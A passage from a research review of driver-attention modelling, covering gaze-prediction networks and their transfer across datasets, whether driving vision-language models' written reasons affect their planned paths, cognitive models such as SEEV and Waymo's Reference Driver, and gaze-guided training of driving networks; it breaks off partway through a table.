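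Jain and Wallace found that neither held consistently. For film reviews, they ranked words by attention weight and by how much the output changed when they removed each word. The correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same order. In one negative review, the network's attention highlighted "waste", but they found another set of attention weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave almost the same output.

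Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's method allowed too much freedom because it involved searching for new weights separately for each text. A real network computes its weights with a component trained along with the rest of the network. They also argued that finding a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

They also showed that some of the tasks did not need learned attention weights. In sorting news articles, a network that gave every word equal weight scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for one with learned weights. Changing the weights on such a task is therefore a poor test of whether attention explains a network's predictions.

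Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to produce unusual weights, and passed those weights to a simpler network that processes each word on its own. When identifying diabetes from hospital notes, the simpler network scored 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the unusual ones and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. For anaemia, however, the unusual weights worked as well as the original ones.

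*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that most of this dispute concerned small networks with a single attention mechanism, unlike transformers. It also describes a method of training networks to give little attention weight to words that they demonstrably rely on. SCOUT's cross-attention weights, for example, therefore need further tests before they can be treated as an explanation of its gaze map. They are a reasonable guess about which parts of the scene mattered, and researchers can check that guess by removing those parts.

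### Do stated reasons affect what a car does?

Most of the evidence about written explanations comes from models that plan a car's path rather than models that predict gaze. These models take camera images, write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" and output a path. Researchers can change the sentence and see whether the path changes.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several versions of such a model on about 50,000 driving samples. Some versions also received background facts as text: the car's current motion, its recent positions and its navigation goal. The table shows how well the planned paths scored over three seconds, where higher is better:

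| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, reasoning and background facts | 92.56 |
| The same, with a contradictory decision put into its reasoning | 92.39 |
| Background facts only | 92.92 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 |

A model with no images or reasoning did as well as the full one, and contradicting the full model's reasoning had little effect. When Song and colleagues mirrored the car's recent movements from left to right, in every case they inspected the model wrote correct arguments for one direction but planned a path in the other. These results also reveal a weakness in the test. A model can score 92.92 without seeing the road, so the scenes require little reasoning about what is there.

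In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the written reasons produced by four existing models. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of each edit, so that a model that reacts to any new wording would not appear to respond to meaning. For comparison, they measured how far the planned path moved when they blanked the camera input.

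NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 model responded most strongly to changes in meaning. Rewriting its written decision moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres, or 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more to having their text removed or replaced with meaningless filler than to most changes in its meaning.

A small response can still be good driving. If someone inserts "the path is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the sentence should not change a safe model's path. But if a model's sentences don't affect its path, they can't explain it.

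Manalu and colleagues also compared stated directions with actual paths. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, although changing its reasons had little effect. The reason and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images and driving instructions. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. That figure may understate the agreement, because the test judged direction by the side on which the path ended. A car that moves slightly to the right around a stopped truck will still end up on the left if the road bends left.

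Chembu and colleagues report that swapping Alpamayo-1.5's reasons left its path unchanged, but they tested this in only one scene. Manalu and colleagues' result, from a set of 349 driving events, is better evidence that the text has some influence. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between accuracy on cause-and-effect questions and the size of path errors. This shows that a model can answer such questions well and still plan poor paths, but it doesn't show whether any particular reason affected a path.

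The best evidence for written reasons comes from *Lost in Fog*, by Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who work at NVIDIA. They added noise or fog to the camera images in 1,996 scenarios, or changed the brightness, and ran Alpamayo R1, an earlier version of the model. When its explanation changed, its path changed about five times as much as when the explanation stayed the same (21.8 metres against 4.1, on a measure that combines the whole path). Path error was also 11.8% lower when the model was allowed to write explanations.

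A changed explanation could therefore serve as a warning that the path has become unreliable. But the explanation may not have caused the path to change, since fog can affect both. The comparison without explanations also changed how much text the model could generate, so the researchers call for stricter controls.

### Making the reason count

Foutter and colleagues tried to train a model to be more consistent. A second model checked five links between the scene, the written description, the justification, the decision and the path, and rewarded agreement. All five links held in 61% of cases, compared with 43% after training for path accuracy alone, but path error was about 4% higher.

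Foutter and colleagues then used an image generator to add hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 road scenes. The new model's reason and path both responded properly in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5, so the difference could easily be luck. They also acknowledge that a model can produce perfectly consistent text and still compute its path in some other way.

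*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach closer to that of a cognitive model. A vision-language model outputs statements about the scene, such as whether there is a red light or how far away the next required stop is. A fixed rule then rejects any proposed path that conflicts with them. If the car's path changes, an engineer can find the statement that caused the change, whether or not it was true.

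The rule raised the driving score by 2.4 points on a set of difficult scenes. Its margin over a control that changed the same frames without using the facts was 2.0 points, but this was statistically uncertain. With exact facts from maps and human labels, the margin was 3.6 points and clearly above zero. Two learned components that received the model's facts as inputs showed no detectable benefit. The model's facts were often wrong, and it missed about a third of red lights in real images. A written rule can therefore make a reason faithful, but it doesn't ensure that the reason is correct.

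### After a missed pedestrian

Suppose the driver at the junction turns left and hits the pedestrian, who has just stepped off the kerb. An eye tracker shows that the driver kept looking left and right along the busier road and never at the pedestrian, and an investigator wants to know why.

With the soft barrier rule, the investigator could represent the last choice of where to look like this (the numbers are invented):

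| Task | Uncertainty | Threshold | Chance of next look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the road to the left | 2.0 | 1.0 | 47% |
| Check the road to the right | 2.0 | 1.0 | 47% |
| Check the pedestrian | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6% |

Lowering the pedestrian's threshold to 0.5 or raising the uncertainty to 3.5 would each increase the chance of a look to 33%. The model is therefore consistent with two explanations: the driver gave the pedestrian too little priority, or felt too sure that the pedestrian would stay put. One accident is not enough to tell which is right, but an experiment at a simulated copy of the junction might be, if it varied the drivers' instructions and the pedestrian's movements separately.

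The investigator could also use a gaze network to predict whether other drivers would have looked at the pedestrian. If its map is bright on the pedestrian, this driver's behaviour was probably unusual. If the map is dark there, drivers in the training recordings may rarely have looked at people in that position, or the network may have failed to detect the pedestrian. The investigator could move the pedestrian, remove the billboard or change the planned turn and see how the map changes. These tests would explain the network's prediction and suggest which features of the junction to study with real drivers.

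A model like LLada might add that a driver looks there "to check whether the pedestrian will cross". That would be reasonable advice, but it doesn't explain why this driver didn't look there.

Even a good cognitive model is of limited use in explaining a single accident. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* notes that the theory of reward and uncertainty predicts how patterns of gaze change, but may not perfectly predict individual eye movements. An investigator would also need evidence beyond both kinds of model to establish whether the driver had noticed a pedestrian in peripheral vision.

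## Which family holds up in new situations?

A model that predicts gaze well for the roads and drivers its developers recorded can still fail in another city, with a novice driver, or when an oncoming car swerves across the road. Gaze networks lose some accuracy on unfamiliar driving datasets, but it is hard to say how much because the datasets differ in far more than their roads. SEEV fits experienced drivers much better than novices. The best test on rare events is of a cognitive model that predicts braking and steering, not gaze.

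### New roads and cameras

The simplest test is to train a network on one dataset and score it on another. In *Towards Robust Unsupervised Attention Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Qi, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained the same network separately on BDD-A, DADA-2000 and SALICON, a dataset of everyday scenes unrelated to driving. The table gives the KL divergence from recorded gaze, where lower is better.

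| Trained on | Tested on BDD-A | Tested on DR(eye)VE | Tested on DADA-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-A | 1.04 | 1.87 | 1.82 |
| DADA-2000 | 1.36 | 2.04 | 1.60 |
| SALICON | 2.11 | 2.74 | 2.59 |

On BDD-A, the network trained on accident videos had a 31% higher error than the network trained on BDD-A. On the accident videos, the network trained on BDD-A had a 14% higher error than the network trained on those videos. Both did far better than the network trained on everyday scenes. Much of what a network learns from one driving dataset is therefore useful on another.

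Comparing scores along a row is misleading. The BDD-A network's error rises from 1.04 to 1.87 when it is tested on DR(eye)VE, but most of that increase seems to come from DR(eye)VE's gaze maps being harder to match. In the same paper, Palazzi and colleagues' network had an error of 1.84 on DR(eye)VE even though it was trained on that dataset.

*FSDAM* reports a change in the opposite direction. After training on 90 examples from BDD-A, its model had a KL divergence (lower is better) of 1.13 on BDD-A, 1.64 on DADA-2000 and 0.77 on DR(eye)VE. It therefore did better on DR(eye)VE, which was new to it, than on BDD-A. The two papers probably prepared the DR(eye)VE maps or calculated the scores differently, so their figures cannot be combined.

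The model in *FSDAM* had the lowest KL divergence on all three unfamiliar datasets, although the four other networks in the comparison had trained on all of BDD-A. One of them had a higher correlation on DR(eye)VE (0.67 against 0.61) despite a KL divergence of 8.78, so the ranking again depends on the measure.

Training on a mixture of datasets may also help. Zhou and colleagues report that LLada outperformed networks trained on a single dataset in KL divergence, by margins ranging from 5% on DADA-2000 to 30% on DR(eye)VE. But LLada's training data included frames from every dataset in that comparison, so the results do not show how well it would perform on a new dataset.

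### What else changes with the road

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2024), in *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention*, examined four datasets: DR(eye)VE, BDD-A, LBW (*Look Both Ways*) and MAAD, which contains the gaze of people who watched DR(eye)VE's videos in a laboratory. They trained and tested networks within each dataset, so they did not measure transfer, but their results explain why cross-dataset scores are hard to interpret.

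One reason is that each team draws its gaze maps differently. LBW's maps spread a single fixation over a large part of the image. ViNet had a KL divergence (lower is better) of 1.21 when trained and tested on DR(eye)VE, 1.04 on BDD-A and 0.31 on LBW. A large target is easier to overlap, so the lower figure on LBW doesn't mean ViNet predicted gaze four times better there. On NSS, which rewards precision, its score fell from 1.99 on DR(eye)VE to 0.26 on LBW.

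The number of viewers matters too. Suppose half of all drivers would look at the motorcycle at a given moment and half at the pedestrian, and a network predicts exactly that. Against a map made from many viewers, its KL divergence is close to 0. Against the gaze of one driver who happened to look at the motorcycle, it is

KL = 1 × ln(1/0.5) = 0.69

although the prediction is perfect. DR(eye)VE has one driver per video, while *DiffAttn* lists 28 viewers per frame for TrafficGaze, which shows urban roads in China, and 30 for a dataset of driving in rain. A network that moves from one of these to another meets a different kind of target as well as different streets.

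The datasets also differ in camera position and video quality. DR(eye)VE's camera is on the roof, while BDD-A and LBW use cameras above the dashboard. In about 10% of BDD-A's videos the camera is off-centre, tilted or partly blocked, and nearly 37% have some fault, such as blur or reflections. About a quarter of LBW's frames are missing, with the worst losses where drivers turn or change lanes. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* also notes inconsistencies in DADA-2000's annotations.

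The datasets also differ in what the drivers are doing. Drivers are slowing down in 47% of frames in BDD-A, 12% in DR(eye)VE and 14% in LBW. At junctions without lights, BDD-A has 15 cases of a driver giving way, DR(eye)VE has 105 and LBW has 238. None of the datasets came with detailed labels for manoeuvres and right of way, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos added them. They could label speed changes from recorded speed in DR(eye)VE and BDD-A, but had to infer changes from camera movement in LBW, which they think probably inflated LBW's share of driving at a steady speed. Comparing the same manoeuvre across datasets therefore depends partly on how it was labelled.

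MAAD and DR(eye)VE use the same videos and differ only in viewing conditions, so they allow a cleaner comparison. On-road and laboratory gaze looked alike when the driver had right of way. When the driver had to yield, on-road gaze peaked at both edges of the picture, where drivers were using side windows and mirrors, while laboratory viewers looked nearer the centre. At one three-way junction, the driver repeatedly checked the intersecting road while the laboratory viewers watched the middle of the picture or passing vehicles.

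The extra error in yielding situations is much smaller on BDD-A than on DR(eye)VE, perhaps because BDD-A's viewers, like the network, could not look beyond the frame. A network could therefore seem robust because it transfers well between two laboratory datasets, yet still mispredict where drivers look at junctions.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos doubt that adding more junction scenes would solve the problem. They found no statistically significant relation between how common a situation was in the data and how well networks predicted gaze in it. They recommend synchronised cameras that cover 180 degrees, videos several minutes long, and laboratory instructions that match those given to drivers on the road.

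### Noise, fog and missing gaze data

Poor camera images can also create a new situation on a familiar road. Qi and colleagues added noise, motion blur and compression to test images, and used an image generator to add fog and snow. On BDD-A, random noise raised the KL divergence of Palazzi and colleagues' network from 1.23 to 2.43, while artificial fog raised it only to 1.29. On DR(eye)VE, the same kind of noise raised it only from 1.81 to 1.87. The network may depend less on image details on DR(eye)VE because a prediction near the vanishing point is often right.

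The fog results are also limited because the gaze maps come from people who saw the original scene in clear weather. Real drivers in fog might look elsewhere, for example at the nearest lane markings, and this test would count a network's prediction of that as wrong.

Qi and colleagues also trained a network without any recorded driver gaze. They used two general saliency networks to generate provisional attention maps for BDD-A's frames, increased the predicted attention on objects such as pedestrians, bicycles and traffic lights, and trained the new network on these maps. Its KL divergence on BDD-A was 1.10, close to the 1.04 achieved with recorded gaze. On DADA-2000 it scored 1.68, better than the 1.82 of the network trained on BDD-A's recorded gaze.

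That is surprisingly good, because one of the two general networks did poorly on BDD-A by itself, scoring 2.25. A simpler network that learned from that network's maps alone improved this to 1.23. Learning from many imperfect maps can average out their errors, but the large gain could also mean that the simpler network learned mainly to favour the road ahead. Scoring a fixed map of average gaze in the same way would help to separate the two explanations.

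### A panoramic view, from a simulator

The forward camera misses much of what drivers see through side windows and in mirrors. *DriverGaze360*, by Govil, Stricker and Rambach, avoids this problem by using a simulator. Nineteen people drove for a total of about nine hours while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Three large screens showed the road, and two smaller pictures served as rear-view mirrors. The five views cover 360 degrees, so the data record a glance in a mirror as a look at the road behind. About 6% of gaze fell on the rear views, in line with the 5–10% that earlier studies found on real roads.

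The drives include about 85 minutes of staged dangers, such as a partly hidden pedestrian stepping into the road. The network takes about half a second of panoramic video and produces a gaze map and outlines of the objects the driver is attending to. Training it to outline all objects as well as predict gaze reduced the KL divergence from 1.127 to 1.092, and training it to outline only the attended objects reduced it to 1.067.

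Govil and colleagues trained earlier networks on the same simulator data for comparison, and also reported results on DADA-2000:

| Network | Simulator, KL divergence | Simulator, correlation | DADA-2000, KL divergence | DADA-2000, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriverGaze360-Net | 1.067 | 0.667 | 1.654 | 0.506 |
| FBLNet | 1.215 | 0.639 | 1.818 | 0.480 |
| DADA network | 1.269 | 0.618 | 1.646 | 0.484 |
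| DR(eye)VE network | 1.293 | 0.613 | 2.065 | 0.451 |
| BDD-A network | 2.566 | 0.400 | 1.820 | 0.440 |

The simulator results do involve new roads, because the researchers trained on six virtual towns and tested on three others. They did not split the data by driver, so the same people may appear in both the training and test data.

Govil and colleagues present the DADA-2000 results as evidence that their method works on real roads. On that dataset, their network has the highest correlation and is a close second on KL divergence. But it is unclear from the paper whether the network was trained only in the simulator or also on the accident videos. Additional training seems likely, because the researchers changed the input from a panorama to a single square image and used another program to outline objects in the videos, and the method needs those outlines to create its training targets.

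If so, the numbers show that the network's design suits real video, but not that gaze patterns learned in a simulator transfer to the road. DADA-2000 could not fully test this transfer, because its view is narrow and its gaze data come from people watching accident clips. Govil and colleagues chose it because no panoramic gaze dataset from real roads was available.

### New drivers

In SEEV, expectancy depends on having learned where events occur, so novices may look in different places from experienced drivers. Bos, Ruscio and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Novice and Experienced Drivers Using the SEEV Model*, tested one set of ratings on both groups. They compared the eight experienced drivers from Cassavaugh and colleagues' intersection study with ten novices, who were 19 years old on average and had been driving for two and a half years. They used the same predicted shares of looking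 time as that study.

| Model | Experienced drivers, R² | Novices, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Three broad areas | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Individual objects at intersections | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| Individual objects, random ratings | 0.062 | 0.070 |

With three broad areas, ratings that suited experienced drivers did not suit novices. Greater variation among the novices could also lower their R², but the slopes of the fitted lines differed significantly between the groups. (The 0.88 is higher than the 0.75 that Cassavaugh and colleagues gave for the same eight people, and Bos and colleagues do not explain the difference.) The model had not worked for experienced drivers at the level of individual vehicles and signs, so there was no working model at that level to apply to novices.

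Experienced drivers looked at the marked objects for an average of 0.70 seconds at a time, compared with 0.50 for novices, and fixated other vehicles at the intersections more often. The two groups spread their gaze about equally widely. Bos and colleagues conclude that experienced drivers search more efficiently.

A modeller could try to repair SEEV by giving novices their own expectancy ratings. For the model to predict the novices' gaze, those ratings would have to come from another source, such as a questionnaire about where they expect traffic. The earlier attempt to get ratings from drivers, for the intersection model, gives little confidence that this would work.

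Gaze networks have had even less testing of this kind. Kotseruba and Tsotsos held out five of LBW's drivers for their test, so ViNet's score of 0.31 there measures its performance on new people. Without a score for familiar drivers to compare it with, we can't tell whether the change of driver lowered the score. DR(eye)VE has only eight drivers, and most of them probably appear in both the training and test videos.

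The driver-gaze networks described so far also take no input that identifies the driver, so they predict the same gaze map for a novice and an expert in the same scene. Outside driving, researchers have adapted gaze maps to individuals. *Few-shot Personalized Saliency Prediction Based on Interpersonal Gaze Patterns* (2023) describes a method that records a new person's gaze on a few selected images, then uses the gaze patterns of people already in its data to predict where that person will look in other images.

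*Driver Glance Classification In-the-wild* (2020) presents a network that developers can tune to a driver's behaviour and anatomy. But the network estimates gaze from a camera pointed at the driver, rather than predicting it from the road. A driving version of the first method would have to handle a moving scene and a driver whose habits change with experience.

### Unusual gaze and accident videos

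Rare events test a network in a different way, because a dataset may contain few examples to learn from. Qi and colleagues selected BDD-A frames in which recorded gaze differed from the average gaze map by more than a set threshold. As they raised the threshold, their original network's error grew from 1.14 to 1.56. After additional training on cropped and blended images, the error grew only from 1.14 to 1.38. The extra training therefore helped most on frames where always predicting the road ahead is least accurate.

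The transfer from BDD-A to DADA-2000 also moves from braking events to accidents, and error is a modest 14% higher there. Both results concern where laboratory viewers look as danger develops, so they don't show whether a network would predict the gaze of a driver who has to avoid the crash.

### A simulated driver in a sudden conflict

Schumann and colleagues modelled what drivers do in such a crisis. Waymo, where four of the seven authors work, calls the model the Reference Driver. It builds on Engström and colleagues' active inference model, which would respond unrealistically fast to a sudden hazard. The new version adds several human limitations and repeats the following steps every 0.2 seconds.

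**Perceiving the other vehicle.** The simulated driver does not receive the other car's exact distance and speed. It has to infer them from the car's apparent size and from looming, the rate at which that size grows. For a car straight ahead, looming is approximately

looming = width × closing speed / distance²

The simulated driver cannot detect that the car in front is getting closer if the car's visual angle is growing by less than about 0.00215 radians per second. For a car 1.72 metres wide, reaching that threshold takes a closing speed of about 1.1 metres per second at a distance of 30 metres, but 4.5 metres per second at 60 metres. A driver who follows at a greater distance therefore takes longer to notice that the car in front is braking.

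**Predicting what it will do.** The program imagines 75 possible futures for the other vehicle, with random changes in its steering and speed. It favours those in which the vehicle obeys the rules of the road:

probability of a future ∝ physical plausibility × compliance with norms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that physics alone gives an oncoming car a 30% chance of drifting across the centre line, and the norm gives drifting a twentieth of the weight of staying in lane. The chance then falls to about 2%. Once the car has visibly broken the rule, the program stops giving extra weight to futures in which the car obeys it again, and all physically possible futures count again. Without the assumption that other cars follow the rule, the simulated driver would be far too cautious, because almost any oncoming car could swerve.

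**Accumulating surprise.** The simulated driver has a plan for the next six seconds and normally just extends it by one step. At each step, the program measures how much worse the plan's expected outcome is than the best possible one. This shortfall is the surprise, ε, which it adds to a running total:

E(now) = E(before) + λε

When E reaches 1, the driver abandons the plan. If each step adds 0.1, E reaches 1 in ten steps, or two seconds. If an imminent collision adds 0.5 per step, it takes 0.4 seconds. λ sets how quickly surprise leads to action.

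To replan, the program then tries 100 sequences of steering and acceleration, keeps the best ten, generates another 100 similar to those, and repeats this for ten rounds. It chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, the same quantity as in the phone simulations. The search is deliberately limited, so the driver can miss the best escape. Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes another 0.2 seconds.

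In one simulation, both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the car in front brakes. The simulated driver needs 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to change pedals, so it starts to slow down after 1.4 seconds.

### How well it matched people

Schumann and colleagues took 12 of the model's main parameters from earlier work and adjusted another 13 by hand, using two kinds of conflict. In the first, the car in front braked suddenly. The model's response times increased with the gap between the cars, much as human response times do in a meta-analysis of braking.

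In the second, an oncoming car swerved towards the driver's lane. The researchers compared the model with 21 or 22 people in each of three versions of a simulator experiment. When the car crossed at a steep angle, most people escaped by steering behind it, towards the opposite lane. When it crossed at a shallow angle, they steered towards the shoulder. At an angle in between, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. The model's median response times were close to people's overall, but in the shallow version it typically steered at least half a second later than they did.

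To test whether the model generalised, the researchers kept every parameter the same and simulated a junction where a car on the right turns into the driver's lane without giving way. They compared the model with the first responses of 52 people in a Canadian simulator study. Half of these people faced a car that had been waiting at the stop line, and half faced a car that approached without stopping. Like them, the model avoided most collisions with the waiting car but often hit the moving one. It also responded faster to the moving car, and its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'.

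This is a stronger result than a good fit to the first two conflicts, because the researchers could not adjust the parameters to the new data. However, they still had to prepare the model for each conflict by programming only the norms that mattered there, such as the rule that the turning car should yield. The model also varied less than people did, since every run used the same parameters. About a tenth of the people facing the moving car crashed without any noticeable reaction. Schumann and colleagues suggest that those drivers may have been distracted, which the model does not represent.

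Changing parts of the model shows why it crashes where people do. Without the gradual accumulation of surprise, it avoided every collision with the moving car at the junction. Without the assumption that others follow the rules, it avoided nearly all of them. Having it evaluate ten times as many plans reduced crashes in the worst version of the oncoming-car conflict from 82% to 52%. But the first two changes made crashes more likely in the shallow version of that conflict, which people usually escaped. Without gradual accumulation, the model braked too early there and crashed in most runs.

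The model does not represent gaze shifts. Schumann and colleagues leave the driver's field of view, and the difference between foveal and peripheral vision, to future work. The simulated driver observes the other vehicle at every step, so it never has to look away from a mirror or a phone to find it. The term for gaining information, which made Engström and colleagues' simulated driver look back at the road, hardly affected the results here. The tests are therefore evidence about how people respond to a hazard in view, not about whether or when they look at it.

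Schumann and colleagues also tested ADAPT, a neural network that predicts how vehicles move, in the oncoming-car conflict and found that it matched human behaviour poorly. They attribute this to its simple training objective and the scarcity of dangerous situations in its training data. A test of one network in one conflict is too little evidence to judge learned models in general, and ADAPT does not predict gaze.

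### What each family needs to move

To adapt a gaze network to a new place, a team would normally record people's gaze there. *FSDAM* suggests that very little gaze data might be enough, since five examples gave a KL divergence of 1.17 on BDD-A, almost as good as the 1.13 from 90. This depends on the network's design, as LLada scored 1.86 after retraining on the same 90 examples.

Preparing the 90 examples took more work than it might seem. To find moments when gaze shifted sharply, the researchers' software searched gaze recordings for 1,000 clips and found 651 candidates. A language model then described the selected examples, and two experts had to correct or replace 38 of the 90 descriptions. A team in a new city could choose its examples at random instead, but would still need recorded gaze to test whether the network worked there. Combined models also need context, although Kotseruba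 and Tsotsos showed with SCOUT+ that a GPS position and a street map can replace most of the hand labelling.

A cognitive model needs less data but more decisions by a modeller. SEEV needs new areas and ratings for each kind of scene, and apparently for each level of experience. Schumann and colleagues' model kept its parameters at the junction, but needed the new norm and a description of the lanes. Drivers in North America may turn right at a red light after yielding, and a modeller would have to change that rule for Europe. Slight changes to the collision penalty or moderate changes to λ also made the model match people much less closely, so the modeller would have to check both settings against local drivers.

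## Does modelling human attention improve automated driving?

Models of driver attention could help guide an automated vehicle, judge how well it drives, or check whether a person at the wheel is watching the road. Driving networks often do better when they focus on selected parts of a scene, but methods that use no human gaze data bring much of the same benefit. Waymo judges its robotaxis against a cognitive model of a human driver, although that model does not predict where the driver looks. The European Union's distraction-warning rule requires a system to monitor the driver's gaze, but not to determine where the driver should look.

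### Masking the image with predicted gaze

A network that learns to drive from examples must learn which parts of each image matter. Human gaze might supply that information, because drivers have already learned what to look for. *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents* (Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of this idea in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

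They recorded 2.7 hours of gaze from people driving in virtual reality. They used the recordings to train a gaze network much like Palazzi and colleagues', but with a separate branch for each navigation command, such as "turn left". The driving networks learned to copy 7.3 hours of driving by an automated driver. This driver followed hand-written rules and received the exact position of every road user, so it needed no visual input.

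The table compares five driving networks trained on different versions of the camera image. It shows their average error in predicting the automated driver's controls and speed, where lower is better.

| What the network received | Error |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.0153 |
| Image dimmed away from predicted gaze | 0.0162 |
| Image blacked out away from predicted gaze | 0.0168 |
| Image blacked out away from average gaze | 0.0385 |
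| Whole image and blacked-out image, in two branches | 0.0114 |

The two-branch network's error was 25.5% lower than that of the network with the whole image. It also learned faster.

The driving network performed almost as well with most of the image blacked out, as long as the visible parts were those where the gaze network predicted a driver would look. Its error more than doubled when a fixed map of average gaze was used to choose the visible parts instead. This is good evidence that the gaze network had learned to do more than highlight the middle of the image, and that the places it highlighted mattered for driving.

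The evidence that gaze improves driving is weaker. Neither kind of masking helped by itself. Only the two-branch network did better, but it also had a second set of image-processing layers. Makrigiorgos and colleagues did not test a two-branch network that received the whole image twice, so the extra layers may account for some of the gain.

None of the five networks drove a car in this test, either. The researchers compared the networks' outputs with the automated driver's on frames it had already recorded. In real driving, a small steering error changes the next camera image, and errors can build up until the car is in a position the training examples never covered.

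### Gaze as a training signal

Later researchers let their networks drive in CARLA. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used gaze to discourage a network from learning shortcuts. Suppose the training images show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can copy the driver perfectly by braking when that light is on, without learning anything about traffic lights. Because the driver looks at the traffic light, the training program can use gaze to distinguish it from the dashboard light.

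GABRIL therefore adds a second term to the training error:

total error = error in copying the driver + λ × mismatch with gaze

The mismatch is the difference between the recorded gaze map and a map of where the network's last image layer responds most strongly, and λ sets the weight of this difference. The car needs no gaze data after training.

The researchers recorded 71 minutes of driving in ten tasks chosen because shortcuts seemed likely. GABRIL improved on plain copying by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. The gain did not shrink in new conditions, which is encouraging. But they trained only one network per method, so some of the difference could be luck, and the gain might be smaller on tasks where shortcuts are less likely.

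The method also assumes that drivers do not look at irrelevant things. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always true, and they discarded drives in which the person was distracted. Otherwise, a driver's glances at a billboard would train the network to respond to billboards.

In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used human gaze to guide a driving network that learns by trial and error. They recorded ten hours of gaze from 20 people driving in virtual reality and trained a separate network to predict it. For the first 500 steps of the driving network's training, a penalty pushed its attention layer towards the predicted gaze map. After that, the driving network could adjust its attention freely. It controlled only the accelerator and brake.

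In an unfamiliar virtual town, the guided network followed another car without a collision in 62% of trials, compared with 18% for the same network without guidance. It succeeded at a left turn across oncoming traffic in 65% of trials, compared with 33% without guidance.

A further test of AEGIS included controls that help separate the benefit of human gaze from the benefit of any sensible guidance. The test used four types of scene in which other vehicles hid a pedestrian or an approaching car. The table gives the average success rate across them.

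| Source of guidance | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 75% |
| Parts of the image that influence the network's own output | 72% |
| Random places | 51% |
| None | 56% |

Guidance from human gaze raised the unguided network's success rate by 19 percentage points, while guidance without human gaze raised it by about 15. The difference is small compared with the variation between training runs. The method without gaze roughly doubled training time, so a team that already has a gaze network could reasonably use that network instead. But these results don't show that human gaze contains much information that a driving network couldn't get another way.

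### FocusDrive: name an object, then plan

FocusDrive, whose gaze predictions have the lowest KL divergence in the W3DA comparison, also has a version that acts as a planner, the part of an automated vehicle that chooses its future path. The planner receives an image from the front camera, a navigation command and the car's speed and acceleration. When it considers a particular object important, it works in four steps:

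1. It names the object, such as a red traffic light.
2. It points to one of 2,040 patches in the image. The visual features of that patch become part of the input for the next steps.
3. It states an action, such as slowing down and going straight.
4. It writes eight points that describe the car's path over the next four seconds.

Liu and colleagues tested the planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded street scenes. The software simulates the planned path and scores it out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time gap, comfort and progress. Other road users move as they did in the recording, so they don't react to the plan.

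After supervised training on example answers, FocusDrive scored 88.9, and a version that reasoned only in text scored 87.6. Reinforcement learning, with the benchmark's score as the reward, then raised the scores to 91.1 and 90.2, reducing the difference from 1.3 points to 0.9.

Nobody recorded human gaze for the planner's training scenes, so this gain should not be credited to it. Important objects were proposed by a risk calculation and a vision-language model. For traffic lights and priority situations, the vision-language model also received the path that the car later took. One annotator then reviewed the proposals, removed mistakes and marked the chosen object's position. These labels covered 13.1% of the training scenes. The recorded gaze in W3DA was used to train the separate gaze-prediction version.

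Choosing an object that helps explain a driving decision differs from watching the road. Vehicles made up 84% of the chosen objects and pedestrians 3%, and the car's plan was to slow down in 89% of the labelled scenes. A driver would also make checks that found nothing, such as looking down an empty side road before pulling out.

Further tests show where the gain came from. All these scores were measured after supervised training. The warm-up is an earlier stage in which the planner was trained to describe and locate many objects.

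| How the planner gave the object's position | Warm-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Not given, text reasoning only | No | 87.6 |
| Coordinates written as text | No | 88.2 |
| Coordinates written as text | Yes | 88.3 |
| Image patch | No | 88.6 |
| Image patch, with its visual features replaced by a location code | Yes | 88.6 |
| Image patch | Yes | 88.9 |

Plain coordinates gave 0.6 of the 1.3 points. The rest came from pointing to a patch, reusing its visual features in the calculation, and adding the warm-up. Differences of 0.3 points could easily come from chance variation in training, and the paper gives no range across repeated runs.

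The experiment therefore supports training a planner to identify and locate an important object before it plans. It does not show that human judgement improved the labels, because the researchers did not train a version on the software's unreviewed proposals. It also does not show that the object the planner identifies determines its path, for the same reasons that apply to written explanations. One could test this by selecting a different patch and measuring how far the path moves.

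### GGDriver: look along the planned path

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, chose where to look without any human gaze data, on the principle that different manoeuvres require different checks. The planner works as follows:

1. It makes a coarse summary of images from four cameras and proposes 64 possible paths.
2. For each path, it marks out a corridor three metres wide and calculates where that corridor would appear in the camera images.
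3. It examines those parts of the images in full detail and adjusts the path. It repeats this process through four layers.
4. It examines the corridor of each final path again, scores all 64 and chooses the best.

Geometry alone determines where the planner looks, so the researchers needed no gaze recordings and no network to select parts of the image. They changed only which parts it examined in detail and compared the NAVSIM scores:

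| Parts examined in detail | Score |
|---|---|
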